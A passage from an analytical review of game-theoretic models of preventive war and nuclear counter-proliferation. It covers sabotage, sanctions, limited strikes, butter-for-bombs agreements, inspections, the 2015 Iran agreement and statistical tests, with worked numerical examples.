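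Schram examined three cases: Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The Syrian case fits best. Israel discovered the reactor in 2006, and its leaders saw a nuclear-armed Syria as an existential threat. Kenkel and Schram (2023) point out in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* that models allowing only war or peace would predict a war. Israel instead disabled Syria's air defences with an electronic attack and bombed the reactor. The strike destroyed a critical part of the program, but the Syrian government could still have tried again.

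The other two disputes ended in invasions, in 2003 and 2022. Hassling may have postponed those wars, but it did not prevent them.

In models with only war and peace, a state that is secretly better at fighting is more likely to fight. Kenkel and Schram also found that adding the option of limited force can reverse this result. In one of their examples, a state with strong cyber-weapons gets a payoff of 0.3 from limited force and 0.2 from war, while a state with weak ones gets 0.05 and 0.1. The stronger state therefore uses limited force and the weaker one goes to war. If limited force were impossible, both would go to war. Kenkel and Schram proved that this pattern depends on whether the things that make a state good at war make it even better at limited force, and not on a particular bargaining procedure.

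### Sanctions that hold power back

In the model in McCormack and Pascoe's *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017), sanctions contain a rival's military power and can smooth out a shift that would otherwise cause a war. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, McCormack and Pascoe assume that sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the state that imposes them. Sanctions that are too weak do not change the balance enough, while sanctions that are too severe may lead the target to arm quickly or attack before they take effect.

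Powell's condition helps explain the danger of severe sanctions. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war but depends on imported parts, and an embargo would cut that chance to 0.3. The embargo would make it the declining state, raising its rival's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, which gives 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.265. This is above the limit of 0.25, so the state fights before the embargo takes effect, unless its rival can credibly promise not to impose one. An embargo that would cut the state's chance only to 0.4 gives 0.17 and does not cause a war.

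Sanctions that stop a weak state from growing stronger do not create this problem, because they don't take away any of its existing power. The state may resent the lost opportunity, but it would gain no more from fighting now than before.

Among McCormack and Pascoe's cases, the effect of sanctions is best documented for Iran in the 1980s. Iran had depended on Western weapons and spare parts, and had to replace them with poor substitutes. Peace Science Digest reports that by the end of the Iran–Iraq War, only 12 of Iran's original 500 helicopters still worked, and it had received only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it ordered before the war. Combat must account for some of the lost helicopters, so the helicopter figure overstates the embargo's effect. The figures suggest that sanctions can limit an army's strength, but they don't suggest that another state would have attacked Iran without the sanctions.

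Sanctions are hard to evaluate as a delaying tactic. McCormack and Pascoe argue that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them, not against the situation before they began. A rival that is stronger after ten years of sanctions may still be weaker than it would have been otherwise. This is a fair point, but because nobody can observe the alternative, it also makes it easy to defend sanctions that achieved nothing.

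Sanctions also reduce trade, so a war would destroy less. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) uses a model that combines trade, diplomacy and war, and finds that decoupling from Russia after 2014 reduced Ukraine's economic exposure to war but made war more likely. In Powell's game with f = 0.2, the declining state tolerates a single jump in its rival's chance of winning from 0.2 to at most 0.47. If less trade lowers f to 0.15, that limit falls to about 0.40. Threatening to impose sanctions only if the other side attacks has the opposite effect, because it adds to the cost of war and leaves trade intact in the meantime.

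### Making victory worth less

Low-level violence might prevent a war even if it does not weaken the rising state. *Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) argued that it can do so by making victory less valuable. For example, a government gains less from capturing an enemy's capital if it then faces years of guerrilla attacks.

In the model, two states can end the violence only if both cooperate. While they are at peace, the violence destroys a small share of each period's benefits. If they go to war without ending the violence, it continues forever and destroys a larger share of what the winner takes. Each state also loses a fixed amount from fighting the war.

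Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 1 per period and 20 in total. War costs each state 2, and the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.2 to 0.6. If the states have already ended the violence between them, they go to war, and the declining state gets 14 and the rising state 2. If they have not, the violence would destroy a quarter of the benefits in every period after a war, but only 5 percent of one period's benefits if they stay at peace. War is then worth 0.8 × 15 − 2 = 10 to the declining state. The rising state can offer that much, so they avoid war and the rising state gets 9.95. After the power shift, both states want to end the violence, and they do.

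Together the two states have 19.95 instead of 16, but the declining state has 10 instead of 14. It would rather end the violence and then fight for an undamaged prize, but it cannot end the violence alone. In Liu's model, therefore, a rising state has a better reason to keep a conflict going than a declining state has to start one. The model also assumes that the declining state would go to war if its rival offered less than promised after the shift, though the declining state might then do better to accept the offer.

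Liu notes that war can become more attractive if violence wastes a lot in peace but does little damage afterwards. Bombing a laboratory may be closer to this case, since it would not normally reduce what a later conqueror could take.

The same reasoning can apply to trade barriers. Liu suggests that the barriers between the United States and China before 2001 made a trade war less tempting by limiting the benefits in dispute. After China joined the World Trade Organization, both the shared market and China's relative power grew, and the United States started a trade war in 2018. This sequence fits the model, but it is weak evidence because so much else changed in those years.

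### Limited force as a way to learn a rival's aims

A rising state may have no hostile intentions, or it may be hiding them until it is strong. Hiding them is very attractive if friendly behaviour guarantees that the state can grow undisturbed. *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that a declining state can reduce this temptation through limited containment short of war. A hostile state then gains less from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions.

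For example, suppose half of all rising states are hostile. If every hostile state pretends to be friendly, a declining state that sees its rival cooperate still faces a 50 percent chance that the rival is hostile. If containment leads 60 percent of the hostile states to stop pretending, 20 of every 70 states that still cooperate are hostile, and the chance falls to about 29 percent.

In *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper, Schram and Yoder also let the rising state decide how large a shift in power to attempt. The declining state sees the attempt and can do nothing, hassle or go to war. In their model, the option of limited responses prevents war and lets a friendly rising state show its aims by holding back. Letting the rising state attempt some costly shifts can also leave the declining state better off.

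They present this as a challenge to the claim that uncertainty often leads to mistaken preventive wars against states without hostile aims. It does not refute Debs and Monteiro's result, because the declining state in their model may not see whether its rival is arming, and the rival cannot build trust by holding back if the declining state cannot tell that it has done so.

### How better hassling can backfire

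In the models above, the rising state knows what its rival can do. But in 2007 Syria probably did not know that Israel could disable Syrian air defences, although it knew that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), a draft of an article published in 2022, uses a four-step game to examine how this kind of secrecy affects a decision to arm.

1. The declining state learns how good it is at hassling. The rising state knows only that its rival is either more or less capable, and how likely each is.
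2. The rising state chooses an investment t, which would increase its chance of winning from p to p + t. Both states see this choice. Investing costs nothing.
3. The declining state goes to war at once or chooses an amount of hassling, h, which lowers its rival's chance to p + t − h. Hassling costs it h²/F, where a higher F means a more capable state.
4. If there is no war, the declining state makes an offer, and the rising state accepts or fights.

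Each unit of hassling reduces what the declining state must concede by one unit. The best amount is F/2, which brings a net gain of F/4. A declining state that cannot hassle tolerates an investment of up to S, the two sides' combined cost of war. One that can hassle tolerates up to S + F/4, because it can undo part of the investment later.

The rising state therefore has two reasonable choices. It can invest the smaller amount that even a less capable rival would tolerate and avoid war for certain, or invest the larger amount that only a more capable rival would tolerate and risk war if its rival is less capable.

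The table follows Schram's two numerical examples, in which p and S are both 0.5. In each example, both types of declining state become better at hassling, and the improvement is public. In the predictability example, F rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for the less capable type and from 1 to 1.1 for the more capable type, and the two types are equally likely. In the emboldening example, F rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for the less capable type and from 0.7 to 1.3 for the more capable type, and the less capable type has a probability of 20 percent.

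| Outcome | Predictability: before | Predictability: after | Emboldening: before | Emboldening: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state's investment | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Response of less capable type | Hassles by 0.25 | Hassles by 0.40 | Hassles by 0.25 | Goes to war |
| Response of more capable type | Hassles by 0.50 | Hassles by 0.55 | Hassles by 0.35 | Hassles by 0.65 |
| Payoff of less capable type | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
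| Payoff of more capable type | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Chance of war | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In the predictability example, the more capable type of declining state at first benefits from secrecy, because the rising state holds back in case its rival is the less capable type and would go to war. After the improvement, the two types are more alike, so the rising state can safely invest more. There is still no war, but arming and hassling both increase, and neither type of declining state is better off.

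In the emboldening example, the types become less alike. The larger investment now brings much more than the smaller one, and the rising state accepts a 20 percent risk of war to get it. With r as the chance that its rival is less capable, and F<sub>L</sub> and F<sub>H</sub> as the two levels of capability, it takes this risk when

(1 − r)(F<sub>H</sub> − F<sub>L</sub>)/4 > r(S − F<sub>L</sub>/4).

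The left side is the gain from investing more if the rival only hassles, weighted by the probability of hassling. The right side is the loss if the rival goes to war, weighted by the probability of war. Before the improvement, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.075. Afterwards, they are 0.14 and 0.07.

"Emboldening" is a slightly misleading name for this result. The rival's improvement hurts the rising state too, lowering its expected payoff from 0.395 to 0.24. The rising state gambles because the cautious choice is worth only 0.10 against a more capable rival, down from 0.375.

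Schram notes that better hassling does not always backfire. It can make a rising state more cautious, and if hassling were nearly free and always worked, a rival might not bother with an expensive program. An improvement that stays secret never hurts the declining state. By Schram's definition, an improvement in hassling backfires only if it benefits neither type and hurts at least one, and it does not backfire if it also makes the declining state better at war.

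### Did American air strikes embolden Saddam?

Schram applies the emboldening result to Iraq. In 1998, after Iraq had turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Schram argues that Saddam concluded more obstruction would probably bring more bombing rather than an invasion, so he took the risk. The model's "investment" here was keeping inspectors out, which protected Iraq's military secrets even though Iraq had no weapons program to hide.

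After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that Iraq could have absorbed another strike, and that he was more worried about revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. A captured leader has reasons to shape his story, but Iraqi records from before the war contain similar views. In one recorded conversation, an adviser told Saddam that the Americans preferred air strikes to sending troops because of their experience in Somalia.

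The hassling account fits the years just after 1998 better than the months before the invasion. Iraq let inspectors back in late 2002, and the United States invaded anyway. By then Saddam had also seen American forces gather for an operation much larger than Desert Fox. Hassling may explain why he thought obstruction was safe at first, but the timing of the war seems to fit better with Debs and Monteiro's explanation that Washington's fear of missing a program grew after 2001.

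Schram also suggests that the predictability result helps explain the Cold War's many proxy conflicts. The Soviet Union could expect the United States to respond to an intervention in Afghanistan by arming rebels, not by starting a nuclear war. This is plausible, but fear of nuclear war would have made a limited response likely even if the United States had been worse at covert operations.

### The closing window

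The models so far deal with the time until the rising state has its weapon. A government planning an attack must also consider how long an attack would still work, because a rival that expects bombing can put its plants underground, spread them over many sites or hide spare equipment.

In the early 2010s, Israeli officials argued that Iran's nuclear program would soon be beyond the reach of an Israeli attack. Iran was installing centrifuges at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, where Israeli bombs might not reach them. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, called this a "zone of immunity". On this view, Israel's deadline was the date when its own attack would no longer work, which could be well before Iran had a bomb. The United States had heavier bombs and therefore more time. But Israel could safely let its deadline pass only if it trusted a future American government to attack on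 its behalf, which is a commitment problem between allies.

Powell's game can include such a deadline. Suppose an attack works only until the rising state moves its program underground, after which the declining state must accept the weapon. Attacking just before the deadline is worth 12.8. If the weapon will arrive k periods after the deadline, the declining state can keep all the benefits until then, so waiting is worth 20 − 9.6 × 0.95<sup>k</sup>. This is 12.57 when k = 5 and 12.94 when k = 6. The declining state therefore attacks before the deadline if the weapon will arrive within five periods of it, and otherwise lets the deadline pass.

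A rising state that buries its weapons program while the weapon is still far off may avoid war, but one that does so when the weapon is nearly finished gives its rival a reason to attack at once.

The deadline also lets delay prevent an attack, whereas without one, moving the known date of a power shift only postpones the war. Suppose the weapon would arrive four periods after the deadline. Waiting would be worth 12.18 to the declining state, so it would attack. If sabotage delayed the weapon by four more periods without changing the deadline, waiting would be worth 13.63, and the state would not attack.

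Sabotage can also lead the rising state to bury its program sooner. Suppose the weapon is ten periods away and the rising state had not planned to bury the program, so war would come in the last period before the weapon arrives. Sabotage delays the weapon by three periods, but the rising state responds by burying the program four periods before the new date. The declining state must then attack at that point, which is when it would have attacked without the sabotage.

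Burial also makes hassling less effective. In Schram's model, this lowers F, so the declining state will tolerate less arming without going to war. This reasoning applies only to attacks on the program, because burying a program does not protect the government from invasion.

### How much time these measures have gained

The same damage can cause very different delays depending on how enriched a plant's uranium already is, though officials often describe the result of sabotage as a number of months. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. Suppose a similar attack disables a third of a plant's centrifuges, so enrichment takes 50% longer. Iran Watch's estimates, given earlier, imply that this would add 248 days to the 496 that 3,132 centrifuges need to make fuel for five weapons from natural uranium. If the plant already had enough uranium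 enriched to 60%, the attack would add only about a week. In both cases, replacing the machines would end the delay.

The effect of Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, is harder to assess. Iraq lost the reactor but then tried to enrich uranium in secret, and outsiders learned the scale of that work only after the 1991 war. The attack certainly delayed any bomb that depended on the reactor, but whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb overall depends on how hard Iraq would have tried without the attack. Bas and Coe's assumption that the program started over accounts for the loss of the reactor but not for the new work being harder to detect.

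The June 2025 strikes on Iran are a more recent test, though a poor one for measuring delay. The American estimates given earlier imply that the strikes gained three to nine months. Another war began in February 2026, about eight months after the strikes, and by then inspectors had lost access to the bombed sites. The models would predict another war after a strike that delays a program briefly and makes it harder to monitor. But the governments involved had other reasons to fight, so the sequence does not show that the strikes caused the later war, or that a longer delay would have prevented it.

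### When delay should calm and when it should inflame

Limited force has the best chance of preventing a war when the program depends on a few large plants that take years to replace and that outsiders can see, as in Syria in 2007. Destroying one reduces the coming shift in power for a long time, and the attacker can tell whether the target is rebuilding. A strike is also less likely to lead to war if the rising state would lose much more from a war than from the strike, which gives it a reason not to retaliate. Sanctions work the same way if they keep the target from growing stronger without threatening the strength it already has.

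The risk of war is more likely to rise when the target can rebuild quickly in secret, especially if it can move the work underground only shortly before the weapon is ready. A strike then gives both sides a reason to hurry. Publicly improving the means of hassling is most dangerous when the rising state already thinks a limited response is very likely and would lose little from a war if that expectation proved wrong.

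The effect of limited pressure also depends on which state is uncertain, and about what. If the declining state can see the rising state's program but does not know its aims, limited pressure may help reveal them, as Schram and Yoder argue. If the rising state does not know whether the declining state would respond with a limited strike or a war, an improvement in the declining state's ability to carry out limited strikes may encourage the rising state to risk pursuing the program. Both kinds of uncertainty are usually present at once, but none of these models includes both.

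## Agreements that freeze or end a program

Sabotage and air strikes delay a program against the rising state's will, but a rising state may also agree to stop in return for trade, aid or an end to sanctions. Both sides seem to have a commitment problem in such a deal. The rising state can take the benefits and build anyway, and the declining state can withdraw them once its rival has complied.

In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), Spaniel recalls that he set out to prove that these deals must fail, but his model convinced him that he was wrong. He had watched President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its program, and thought that power politics would doom the idea.

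### Paying a rising state not to build

In Spaniel's chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, the rising state chooses whether to build weapons, and building is expensive. A simple version of the model adds this choice to Powell's game and has three steps in each period.

1. The rising state decides whether to build a weapon, at a cost of m. The weapon would be ready in the next period.
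2. The declining state sees this decision. It attacks, or it offers a share of this period's benefits.
3. The rising state accepts the offer or fights.

As before, δ = 0.95, f = 0.2 and the rising state's chance of winning is 0.2. Suppose the weapon would raise that chance to 0.4 and cost 1, the same as one period's benefits. These numbers are illustrative, not Spaniel's. The declining state would rather let the rising state build this weapon than fight, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.47 found earlier.

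A rising state that builds gets nothing in the first period and 0.32 in every later one. That is worth 6.08 today, or 5.08 after subtracting the cost of the weapon. If the declining state instead pays it x in every period, the payments are worth x/(1 − δ). The rising state has no reason to build as long as

x/(1 − δ) ≥ δp<sub>2</sub>(1 − f)/(1 − δ) − m.

In the example, x must be at least 0.254. The table compares a deal at 0.27 with the alternatives.

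| Outcome | Rising state | Declining state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 3.20 | 12.80 | 16 |
| Rising state builds | 5.08 | 13.92 | 19 |
| Payment of 0.27 in every period | 5.40 | 14.60 | 20 |

Both states do best under the deal because none of the benefits are lost to building the weapon or fighting a war. The rising state does not have to commit to future restraint, because in each period the payments it expects are worth more than what a weapon would bring. The declining state has a reason to keep paying, because its rival would respond to a missed payment by building. If it kept everything for one period and its rival built in the next, it would get 14.22 in total, less than the 14.60 from the deal.

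The deal depends on the cost of the weapon. If the weapon cost less than about 0.3, forgoing it would save so little that the declining state would do better to stop paying and let its rival build. If it cost more than about 2.9, the rising state would not build even without payments. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an early version of the model, describes a similar range, in which the weapon is cheap enough for the rising state to build but expensive enough that it would rather not.

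Payments are also unnecessary if the program is visible and the weapon would raise the rising state's chance of winning above 0.47. The threat of attack then deters that state from building the weapon, as in Debs and Monteiro's case of open arming, and its rival gives it only the 0.16 needed to prevent a war. A state that could build a more powerful weapon may therefore get less than one that could build a weaker weapon.

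Duck of Minerva gives Libya, South Korea and Australia as possible examples of such deals. It also cites President Kennedy's 1963 prediction that there might be 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, although there are only about nine even now. The small number is weak evidence for the model, since many governments may never have wanted the bomb. It is also hard to tell a government that gave up a program because it was paid from one that took the money but would have dropped the program anyway.

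Some governments have used their programs to bargain. *Proliferation Persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation by Volpe (2015), describes how Japan in the 1960s played up the possibility of going nuclear to get the United States to return Okinawa. Pakistan used its program to obtain more American military support in the Carter and Reagan years.

### A threat of war that grows stronger

If such deals can work, it is unclear why a rising state would build weapons anyway. Spaniel (2015) proposed that some states build because the threat of preventive war is weak today but will be strong later. The declining state would have to make concessions now in exchange for restraint, but could stop making them once it could credibly threaten an attack.

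Suppose the weapon would raise the rising state's chance of winning to 0.6. The declining state has just finished a long war, so fighting this period would lower its payoff by an extra 3. An attack now is therefore worth 9.8 to it, while letting its rival build is worth 10.88. It will have recovered by the next period, and from then on it would attack any program it found.

If the rising state builds now, it gets 8.12 after paying for the weapon. If it waits, it can get at most 1 today, and the threat of war will then hold it to 0.16 per period. Waiting is therefore worth no more than 4.04, so it builds. A permanent payment of 0.41 per period would have given it 8.2 and its rival 11.8, which is better for both. But in this case the declining state cannot credibly promise that payment, because it would cut the payment as soon as it had recovered, and the rising state could no longer respond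 by building.

If the exhaustion were permanent, the payment of 0.41 would hold, because the rising state could always respond to a cut by building.

Spaniel applies the argument to the Soviet program, which produced a bomb in 1949. He argues that exhaustion after the Second World War made an American attack implausible, but that Moscow feared a later one and built the bomb while it could. A British attack was also implausible. In 1945 Churchill had his planners study a surprise attack on Soviet forces, but his advisers dropped the idea as infeasible.

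As described earlier, Bas and Coe argue that Washington held back because it thought a Soviet bomb was many years away. Their account is compatible with Spaniel's, which concerns why Moscow hurried. Spaniel's is harder to confirm, because Stalin had good reasons to want a bomb whatever he expected the Americans to do later. Supporting it would require evidence that Stalin would have accepted a deal if he had trusted the United States to keep it.

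A rising state may also build because it fears losing the ability to do so later. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a summary of a talk on the same argument, gives this as one of two main reasons states build despite the possibility of a deal. In the first example, where the weapon raises the chance of winning to 0.4, suppose an embargo will make building impossible after this period. Building now is worth 5.08, while waiting is worth at most 4.04 because the declining state will have no reason to make concessions once the option is gone. An embargo announced well in advance may therefore speed up the program it is meant to stop.

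### Why deals come early or late

The deals Spaniel describes save the cost of building a weapon. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe set a stricter condition, concluding that two states can make a deal only if there would otherwise be a damaging conflict. They found that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when the other side believes the program is close to success, and less likely in between.

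The punishments for cheating may explain the gap. A state faces sanctions for breaking an early deal and an immediate attack for breaking a late one. In the middle of a program, sanctions may be too mild to deter cheating, and an attack may not yet be worthwhile for the state's rival.

Although the punishment is harsher, a late deal has to be more generous than an early one because the rising state is giving up a weapon it has nearly built. A state that expects a generous offer later will therefore refuse a modest one now.

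The two-stage program described earlier shows how this happens. The first stage succeeds 30 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and success raises the chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the declining state always knows which stage the program has reached.

- If both states expect an attack once the program reaches its second stage, carrying on is worth about 3.8 to the rising state and 13.5 to its rival. The missing 2.7 is the expected cost of war. An early deal would save it, and the rising state would want only about 0.19 per period to stop.
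- If both expect a late deal that pays 0.27 per period instead, carrying on is worth about 5.3 to the rising state and 14.7 to its rival. These add up to the full 20, so an early deal has nothing to save.

A government that is known to prefer a late bargain to war makes an early bargain harder to reach. It could avoid this by committing never to offer a late bargain, but when the time came it would still prefer that bargain to war.

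Bas and Coe report that the historical record of deals over nuclear programs supports their predictions. The support can only be modest, because few states have pursued nuclear weapons and fewer have agreed to stop. A deal can also change how historians see a program, because nobody knows whether a state that gave up early would have got much further.

Volpe instead argues that a state gains most from a bargain when it first learns to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways of making fissile material. At that point, its threat to build a weapon is believable, and its promise not to build one is still fairly easy to verify. As the program advances, the threat grows but the promise loses value. He contrasts North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its program in return for energy supplies with its reluctance in 2007 to disable a more advanced program.

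Bas and Coe agree with Volpe that late deals require more of the parties, but they disagree about who gains. Bas and Coe expect the rising state to receive more, while Volpe expects it to do more to reassure its rival and to keep less. His view depends on how easily outsiders can check an advanced program.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In Spaniel's model, the declining state can see whether its rival is building. If it could not, the rising state might take the payments and build in secret. Inspectors might prevent this, but states seldom use them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

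Their model starts from the temptation to cheat. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret work produces a weapon, and s the chance that the other side detects the work if it does not. A deal can deter cheating if

δ[λ + s(1 − λ)] × surplus ≥ δλ × gain − m.

The surplus is what the deal saves compared with the punishment for breaking it. The gain is how much more the rising state would get with a weapon than if its rival caught and punished it. The left side is the most the rising state can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance of discovery. λ appears there too because a finished weapon also reveals the cheating.

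Deterring cheating never requires perfect inspections. In the example, the punishment is war, so the surplus is 4 and the gain is 9.6 − 3.2 = 6.4. If the program costs nothing and λ is 20 percent, s must be at least 15 percent. If better engineers in the rising state raise λ to 40 percent, s must be at least 40 percent.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This goes against Debs and Monteiro's view that hidden arming can explain preventive war. A state that is not arming could let the inspectors in.

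However, inspectors may also learn how a base is defended, which officials are disloyal or how weak the army is. The inspecting state can then do better in a war and may prefer attacking to keeping the deal.

The information inspectors gather sets a second limit on deals. In the example with λ at 20 percent, the rising state can always expel the inspectors and work openly on a weapon, which is worth about 4.3 to it, so a deal must give it at least that much. The declining state can keep all the benefits for one period and attack in the next, using what the inspectors learned. No deal can satisfy both states if this information raises the value of war to the declining state from 12.8 to more than about 15.5. If it let the declining state win with probability 0.9 in a war that destroyed only 5 percent of the benefits, war would be worth 17.1 to that state, and no deal could hold even if the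 inspectors caught every violation.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this is what happened in Iraq. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programs, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam. American intelligence needed inspections because Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work. Washington learned of important parts of the earlier programs only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Saddam thought that proving his innocence might lead to his overthrow, whereas the unarmed state in the earlier example of Debs and Monteiro's model lost nothing by proving its innocence.

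They find the same difficulty between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The naval limits of those years succeeded because spies could count large warships under construction, so the treaty needed no inspectors. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons each side could watch from outside.

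Coe and Vaynman's evidence is stronger for including what policy makers said in private as well as in public. But a government that wants to keep its weapons has good reason to complain about spying, so its complaints do not prove that spying was the obstacle to an agreement.

The problem should be milder for limits on enrichment, which are easier to verify, than for limits on weapons design. Plants that make fissile material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without visiting military bases. Weaponization needs little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors might have to visit many bases to rule it out, which would reveal more of the state's other secrets.

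### Expiry dates and the 2015 agreement with Iran

The 2015 agreement with Iran followed this pattern by concentrating on fissile material. It left Iran with about 6,000 centrifuges and limited both its level of uranium enrichment and its stockpile of enriched uranium. The main limits were set to last ten to fifteen years. In return, Iran received sanctions relief. Iran's estimated breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year.

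Good Authority's *Bargaining theory and the Iran deal* (2013) described the talks as bargaining over this interval. The deal did not have to remove Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon, as long as the United States could detect a violation and respond in time.

The United States and its partners agreed to lift the limits while Iran would still have its enrichment plants. In the simple version of Spaniel's model, a deal with a final period cannot last even until that period. The declining state has no reason to make the last concession, because the rising state is about to build weapons anyway. The rising state foresees this and builds a period earlier, which gives the declining state a reason to stop making concessions earlier still, and so on back to the first period.

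The deal can hold if both states think it may continue. In the first example, with the lowest acceptable payment of 0.254, the declining state keeps paying as long as the deal has at least an 88 percent chance of surviving from one period to the next. The prospect of renewal therefore affects both states' behavior long before the deal expires.

Critics of the Iran nuclear agreement (JCPOA) thought power would shift toward Iran when the limits expired. According to *Iran's Nuclear Chess*, from the United States Institute of Peace, they wanted to dismantle much of Iran's nuclear infrastructure and extend the limits well beyond ten to fifteen years. *Much, Much More on the JCPOA* (2015), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, called the agreement a very good deal for Iran because Iran could continue its centrifuge research, gradually expand its capabilities, and eventually be treated as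 a normal nuclear state. If everyone expected Iran to build a bomb after the limits expired, its power would jump on a known date. In the model, such a jump postpones a war without preventing it.

Supporters thought the limits were valuable even though they were temporary. Carnegie Endowment (2015) judged that the restrictions would help avoid worse alternatives, including war, and would measurably increase confidence during the agreement's term that Iran would not seek nuclear weapons. Supporters also thought Iran might never build a bomb, even after the limits ended and it regained the option. In ten or fifteen years, the parties might agree on new limits, or a different government in Tehran might not want a bomb. Iran would also still belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build one.

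Much of the disagreement therefore concerned how likely Iran was to build a weapon after the limits ended. The critics did not need to show that this was certain, because in the earlier example of a program that succeeds by chance, a modest risk in each period was enough to cause an attack. But the limits would have ended gradually and publicly, which gave Iran's rivals years to negotiate an extension or prepare a response. Whether ten years of restraint would have made an extension more likely depends on Iranian and American politics, which the models do not include.

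Neither reading was tested, because the United States left the agreement in 2018, before the main limits expired. Iran then expanded its enrichment. Ford (2025), in *Snapping Back and Looking Forward*, wrote that the deal was in tatters and that even Iran's temporary restraint was over. His description is accurate, but it does not show that the expiry dates caused the failure, because the United States, the declining state in these models, stopped complying first.

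Good Authority warned in 2013 that Iran could not commit its future governments and that the United States could not easily commit itself either. Lifting the most serious sanctions required action by Congress, and Washington could not guarantee that Israel would not attack or that Saudi Arabia would not seek its own bomb.

Bell et al. (2023) argue that the United States will find nonproliferation deals harder to make and uphold in future, and will have to offer larger concessions to get them. Larger concessions make sense if a deal requires the rising state to give up something it cannot quickly recover, such as a stock of enriched uranium. If that state thinks its rival may leave the deal, it will want more of the concessions in advance. But once it has received most of them, it has less to lose by breaking the deal, so the rest of the agreement becomes harder to enforce.

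## How well the models predict what states have done

The models predict that a state is more likely to use force if it expects a rival to become much stronger. This is easier to test across many cases than in a single one, because people can disagree about what most single cases show, including the nuclear agreement with Iran.

### Expected power and the start of wars

The models explain preventive war by what leaders expect, which records of past military strength do not measure. A successful preventive war also stops the power shift that prompted it, so the shift never appears in the data. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that another state was more likely to start a war against a state whose expected chance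 of winning a future war had increased.

This is the direction Fearon and Powell predict, but a forecast shows what a well-informed observer could have expected, which may differ from what leaders expected. Levy points out that the standard measures of national strength used in statistical work on power shifts capture gradual changes in armies, economies and populations but miss sudden jumps, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear program. Leaders also differ in the kinds of power they fear. In the mid-1930s, France worried most about the German army and Britain about German air power. Such measurement errors usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are not a strong reason to doubt the direction of Bell and Johnson's result.

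Sobek, Foster and Robison, in *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012), found a similar pattern for nuclear programs. The closer a state came to having a weapon, the greater the risk that another state would attack it, especially over territory. Once it had the weapon, the risk dropped sharply, though not below the risk for states that never sought one. The link with territory fits the bargaining models, because it suggests that declining states try to settle old disputes while they are still strong. But the pattern may also arise partly because states that expect an attack hurry their programs.

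### Which nuclear programs states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a strike as seriously considered if leaders authorised it or asked another country to help with it, or if leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for it in private.

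States were more likely to attack a weapons program, or seriously plan to, if they had fought the state that ran it before, if that state was highly autocratic, and if the two had different foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to hold attackers back.

The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict is large but imprecise. The coefficient is 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If this is a logit coefficient, a common form for yes-or-no outcomes, earlier violent conflict multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent range from about 2 to more than 100. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, reports that rerunning the original code on the original data gave the same figure. This confirms the calculation but not the judgements about which cases to count.

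These findings support the bargaining models only indirectly, because none of the three factors measures how much a bomb would change the chance of winning a war. Earlier conflict may show that two states have an important dispute, which the models require. The effect of autocracy is harder to explain with the models, because Fearon's declining state need not think its rival aggressive, whereas Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that states attack when they fear what a particular government would do with the bomb. The models could explain it if autocracies are better at hiding their programs, but then a democracy should be as likely to be attacked as an equally secretive autocracy.

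Most of the attacks also took place during wars already under way. The Allies raided a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Attacking a program adds little to the burden of a war already being fought, so these cases are weak evidence about whether the program caused the war. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. *The Reputation for Restraint* (Bélanger 2018) counts two by the United States alone, the 1998 bombing and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With so few events, the choice of which attacks to count as peacetime strikes can change the results.

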